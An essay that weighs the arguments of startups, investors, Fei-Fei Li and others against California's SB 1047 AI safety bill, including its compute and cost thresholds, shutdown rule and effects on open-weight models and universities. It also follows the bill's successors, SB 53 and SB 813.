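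The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill did not reach other states. The firm relied on opinions in a 2023 Supreme Court case, but in that case the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised outside the state. By analogy, California could probably have set conditions for offering a model to Californians, but it is less clear that it could have told a company in Texas what to do before training one. Moving out of California might have freed a developer from some of the duties that applied before release, but not from the rules on release unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

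The bill's duties gave only the companies subject to them a reason to move. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, counted more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised money since 2020. Very few of those startups can have spent $100 million on computing for a single model.

The wider evidence on relocation is mixed. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. But Bay Area companies took more than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year, over $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Law. A coalition letter reproduced in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) made the more modest argument that losing even a few successful startups would be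 expensive because California's budget depends heavily on capital gains taxes.

A developer could also stay in place but withhold a product. Andreessen Horowitz observed that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Withholding a product would be the more serious danger for startups, because those that use it would lose access. But Apple's dispute was over a competition law, so it is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a duty to test for catastrophic risks.

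### Engine's case about thresholds

Engine's *SB 1047* (2024), the letter of August 6, is more careful than Y Combinator's. Engine accepted Wiener's statement that the bill would at first apply to only a handful of developers, but argued that startups would still be worse off. Engine said the thresholds would cover more companies over time, and the bill would discourage companies from developing models, leaving startups with fewer models to choose from and higher prices.

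Engine based the first argument on the falling cost of computing. But the bill covered only models that passed both the computing and cost thresholds, so cheaper computing would have reduced its reach. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill. A developer would then have to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million. The cost threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

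More companies could still have come under the bill by spending more. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If computing prices halved every year, a developer keeping up with that growth would roughly double its spending annually, and could go from $30 million to about $126 million in two years. The firm wrote that several startups in its portfolio had received well over $100 million to pay for training, though the bill counted only the computing for one model, not a company's whole budget. Wiener's assurance that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was too simple, because a startup with a few hundred million dollars can also be a large lab.

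Andreessen Horowitz used the wrong threshold when it tried to show that this was already happening. It listed three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP and expected the number of such models to at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26 FLOP, which none of the three had reached.

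### What regulators could change

Engine also feared that regulators would move the thresholds. The June text allowed the new Frontier Model Division to change both computing thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold. a16z complained that this power had no guardrails, but the Division had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, target the models posing the greatest risk, and consult the open-source community and others.

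On fine-tuning, however, the startups had found a real gap. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP had no minimum cost attached, so the Division could have lowered it as far as the evidence seemed to justify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had suggested it might do so if research showed that a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to make a safe model dangerous. Startups that adapt large models would then have become developers with all the duties in the bill. The risk remained when Engine wrote, but the $10 million minimum added later that month removed it.

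A startup that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a large open model would have had no duties under either version of the bill, even if the original model was a covered one. At the bill's implied rate of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, $200,000 buys 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/150 of the fine-tuning threshold. The startup's spending is also 1/50 of the $10 million minimum in the final bill.

a16z claimed the opposite, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. It had noticed that the definition of a derivative included copies with very small changes. But the duties for a derivative belonged to the developer, and a company that had made only small changes was not one. The definition kept the original developer responsible for the altered copy. The startup would have remained exposed to ordinary negligence claims, as it was without the bill. It could also have lost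 access to a model it rented if a court ordered the developer to shut that model down.

### Fewer companies building models

Engine's other argument would apply even if startups had no duties. Startups benefit when many companies compete to sell or give them models, and Engine thought penalties for developers would send "a clear signal against model development".

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, went further and called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that this made no sense when Meta and Google were both opposing the bill. Their opposition is decent evidence that they did not expect to profit from it, but a rule that large companies dislike can still hurt smaller ones more. Writing a safety protocol and hiring auditors costs a good deal whatever the size of the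 model, so the burden would have been heaviest for a company just above the $100 million threshold. A company below the threshold would have had none of these costs, which would have given it an advantage over Google.

If the bill had reduced competition, it would therefore most likely have done so by leading companies to stop at $90 million when they might otherwise have built something larger. How many companies would have stopped depends on how much the duties cost. Wiener argued that the duties added little, since the large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models, but smaller developers had made no such promise. Engine did not estimate the cost or name a developer that was reconsidering a model because of the bill.

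Engine made its last attempt to stop the bill at the end of August, when it and seven other groups asked Newsom in a letter to veto it. NetChoice (2024) and the other signatories acknowledged the amendments but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". They called the catastrophic harms it targeted theoretical, because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case.

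They also pointed out that the cost test relied on the average market price of cloud computing, which is hard to determine because large customers negotiate private discounts. This would have mattered for a model that cost about $100 million, though the bill let developers make their own estimate as long as it was reasonable. No plausible price would have put a startup spending $200,000 over the threshold.

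## Would SB 1047 have harmed open source and universities? Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

Fei-Fei Li's op-ed, which Fortune published on August 6, 2024, the same day as Engine's letter, centered on SB 1047's duty to switch a model off, which opponents called the "kill switch". Liability might make a developer reluctant to release a model, but this duty could make open release impossible, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

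### Li's argument

Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the largest companies. She repeated the founders' complaint that no developer can predict every use of a model. She also objected to the shutdown rule, which she described as requiring every model above a certain size to include a mechanism for shutting it down at any time. She argued that programmers who feared losing the models they had downloaded would hesitate to build on them or to collaborate, and that open-source work would shrink.

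Li thought this would hurt universities badly, and she predicted "a death knell to academic AI". She reasoned that universities have far less data and computing power than large companies and depend on models that others share. Computer science students, for example, study open-weight models.

Li also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and called its size threshold arbitrary. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but said the bill would cover them if the country invested more in public-sector AI, as she had urged President Biden to do. She wrote that she was not against governing AI, and offered to work with Wiener on a different law.

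### What the shutdown rule covered

Li's description of the shutdown rule was wrong. Almost seven weeks before the op-ed appeared, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had rewritten the rule so that a developer only had to be able to stop the copies it controlled, not copies on other people's computers. The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself.

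The June text would have let the Attorney General ask a judge to order the deletion of a model and its weights, which was the closest the bill came to the deletion Li feared. But the order would have applied to whoever had broken the law, and a student would not have broken it by downloading a copy.

In June, Y Combinator's founders had made the broader claim that the kill switch and the safety evaluations together "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener replied on July 1 that he had never intended the shutdown rule to apply to models outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". He added that the open-source community would have a seat on the new regulator's board and an advisory council of its own. He had answered the complaint about the kill switch, but he did not explain how a developer could pass a safety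 evaluation for a model that anyone can alter.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, answered Li in an open letter. He pointed out that the shutdown rule did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The bill did not require developers to predict every use, he added, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes. He also argued that companies able to spend $100 million on training a model "are not exactly 'little-tech'", and complained that Li offered no other way to deal with those catastrophes. Marcus was right about the text, but a law can still hurt startups and universities it does not cover if it discourages larger companies from sharing their models.

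### Would developers have stopped releasing models?

The bill could have had that effect even without requiring developers to shut down released copies. In the California Legislature's final text, the requirements on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but the rules on release had no such limit. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If either posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release the model.

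Suppose a company has spent $150 million on computing to train a model and wants to post the weights. In tests, the model refuses to help with biological weapons. The company still has to consider what happens when someone removes the refusals, which costs little. If the model knows little that would help an attacker, removing them does no great harm and the company can release it. If it would help an attacker seriously, the company probably cannot post the weights, but it might still be able to sell access, because it can monitor customers and cut them off.

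The bill also listed factors for courts to consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". That comparison could have counted against an open-weight developer, which cannot filter traffic or ban accounts. It would not have been conclusive, but a cautious company lawyer would have taken it into account.

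Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 in a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies share them, and that if the law held developers liable for misuse, their "natural response" would be to stop sharing them. She allowed that the risks of dangerous open models might justify the precaution, but thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise, and cited NTIA's July report. As an example of a company holding back, she gave Meta's decision not to release a multimodal Llama model in Europe. This example is more relevant than Apple's dispute with the European Union because Llama models are open-weight. But Meta was responding to European rules, so its decision is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to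 liability for misuse.

Lofgren repeated the mistake about the kill switch and added that no entrepreneur would build on a system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time", though startups already build on closed models, whose developers can cut off access at any time.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener the next day. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face is a site where developers share them. They objected that the bill required developers to identify tests giving "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, including those that other people would make. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They did not mention the kill switch.

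The comparison with a word processor is weak in one respect. A word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, and the bill covered only catastrophes that a model had helped cause. But the developer of an open model has no more control over its users than the maker of a word processor. The August amendments met part of the objection by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", since a developer can take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a harm. The bill still banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

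Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He corrected her about the kill switch, writing that a developer that has open-sourced a model is "no longer responsible for being able to shut down the model". He again described the testing duties as modest, but did not respond to her prediction that developers would stop releasing models.

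Other supporters came closer to answering it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign website, stated that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it had no "highly hazardous capabilities". In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi pointed to the rule that made anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily responsible for their own version. The original developer would still have been responsible for cheap modifications.

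Yoshua Bengio replied in a Fortune op-ed on August 15. Bengio (2024) wrote that the exception to the shutdown rule was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers, but conceded that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He supported open source but did not think it was always good. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but the developer could not take the model back. Bengio wanted a democratic process, rather than "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident", to decide how much risk was acceptable.

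Bengio and Lofgren therefore agreed that the bill could prevent some releases, but disagreed about whether those releases were dangerous enough to prevent. That depends on how many future models could have caused serious harm once someone removed their safeguards, which nobody knew in 2024. If there were many, startups would have lost access to more models, but California would also have had more reason to stop the releases.

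Lofgren still opposed the bill after the August amendments. She and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly on August 19 (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They credited Wiener with "great improvements" but wrote that the bill still gave developers an incentive to keep their most capable models closed. They also argued that it would do little to stop weapons, because developers could release models in another state and Californians could download them. This weakens their other argument, because California's startups and universities could download the models too.

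### Universities

Li's concern about universities has two parts: the models they train and the models they study.

Her concession largely settles the first. No university was close to spending $100 million on computing for a single model. Mozilla and its co-signers also warned that academic institutions would soon pass the computing threshold, but like Engine they overlooked the cost threshold. State universities may not have been subject to the bill, because it defined a developer as a "person" and ended its list of persons with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California was therefore arguably exempt, but Stanford, a private university, was not. If Stanford ever spent that much on a model, the case for testing it would be as strong as for a company's model, because the danger does not depend on who trained it.

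The bill's possible effect on the models that universities study is a more serious concern. When Li wrote, every publicly released model was below the threshold, so the bill would not have affected the open models her students were using. It could have limited access to later, larger ones. This would have most affected researchers who needed the weights of the most capable models, for example to study how such a model produces its answers. But many university laboratories could not have afforded to run a very large model even if it were free to download.

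SB 1047 would have helped address that shortage of computing power by creating CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Lofgren and Mozilla both praised the idea. Li's op-ed called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute. The promise was weak, though, because under the final text work could begin only if the legislature funded it in a budget. Lofgren and Eshoo noted it was unclear where the money would come from.

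### Bias and deepfakes

Li was right that SB 1047 did not deal with bias or deepfakes. When Lofgren made the same criticism, Wiener answered that the California legislature usually handles such problems in separate bills, and he listed nine that it was considering. On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) listed the AI bills Newsom had signed that month, including five of Wiener's nine. Those five covered deceptive election material, digital replicas of dead performers and tools for detecting AI-generated content. The list did not include AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated tools that make decisions about people. Li's criticism was therefore fairer about bias than about deepfakes, but leaving these problems to other laws was not a defect in SB 1047.

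### Li's startup and Congress

The op-ed did not mention that Li had founded an AI company, World Labs, or that its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against SB 1047 at the time. In an opinion piece for The Guardian, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Li of having "parroted" the firm's misleading claims without disclosing the connection. Fortune did mention World Labs when it reported the veto, and said the company had raised $230 million.

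Readers should have known about this in August. Those who cannot check the text of a bill have to decide how far to trust the writer, and an investor's interest is relevant to that decision. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later told Fortune that he was "clearly" biased as a venture capitalist and that he had been driving the debate on SB 1047. But Li's investors do not make her arguments wrong. Her claim about the kill switch was wrong because of what the bill required. Mozilla, a critic with different interests, also raised the concern about releases. Bengio's op-ed carried a note that Wiener's office had helped arrange it, and his arguments need to be judged on their merits too.

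On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Their letter prominently cited Li's op-ed, Lovely reported in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). According to extracts from the article on the website Cabinets of Wisdom, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also cited the op-ed and described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Neither the letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned World Labs.

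Roll Call (2024) counted the eight Democrats among the critics who urged Newsom to veto the bill. His veto message did not mention open models or universities, so it is hard to tell how much Li's argument influenced him.

### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of three experts who would help the state write better rules. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Li called that day for policy based on scientific evidence. She also signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a proposal co-written by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. It called for a better understanding of AI's risks, more openness about how developers design models, and monitoring after release. The proposal partly provided the alternative Marcus had asked for,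 but it was a plan for gathering evidence and contained no specific rule against catastrophes.

The working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify". It also found that evidence of AI models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown since the group's March draft. Li's op-ed did not discuss those weapons.

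Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that violate it. The law also keeps the proposal for CalCompute, which was the part of SB 1047 most useful to universities. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says a state consortium will draw up the plans for it.

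SB 53 dropped the duties that had worried open-source developers. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a risky model, and Wiener's office stated that it creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. Open-weight developers can publish a safety framework as easily as closed-model developers. Reporting incidents may be harder for them, because they cannot see what people do with copies of their models.

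Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The statement did not mention open source.

Y Combinator's coalition, the American Innovators Network, was less pleased. Its *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* lists Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz among the network's partners. The day after the signing, its *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) welcomed the aim of greater transparency but warned that regulating models state by state could create "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" and hurt Little Tech. This objection concerns the burden of compliance rather than a de facto ban on open source. Following fifty sets of rules would be expensive for a startup, but SB 53 places its main duties on large developers.

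Engine is not among the network's listed partners. The letter it signed against SB 1047 objected to regulating the development of models instead of their misuse, and that objection would also apply to SB 53. The letter's prediction that companies would build fewer models is harder to apply to SB 53, because it rested largely on penalties and liability that the new law omits or reduces.

Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step" in a statement to KQED (*Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Meta had released some of the best-known open-weight models, so it would have had good reason to object if it thought the law threatened them.

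In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, another bill based on the group's recommendations. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, it sets up a system for independent organizations to assess AI models starting in January 2027. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer can release a model without an assessment.

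American companies kept releasing open-weight models after Newsom signed SB 53, including Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines in 2026. Nobody has counted the models that developers withheld, so the law may have prevented some releases. The releases that did happen are also poor evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 does not make developers guard against what others might do with their models.
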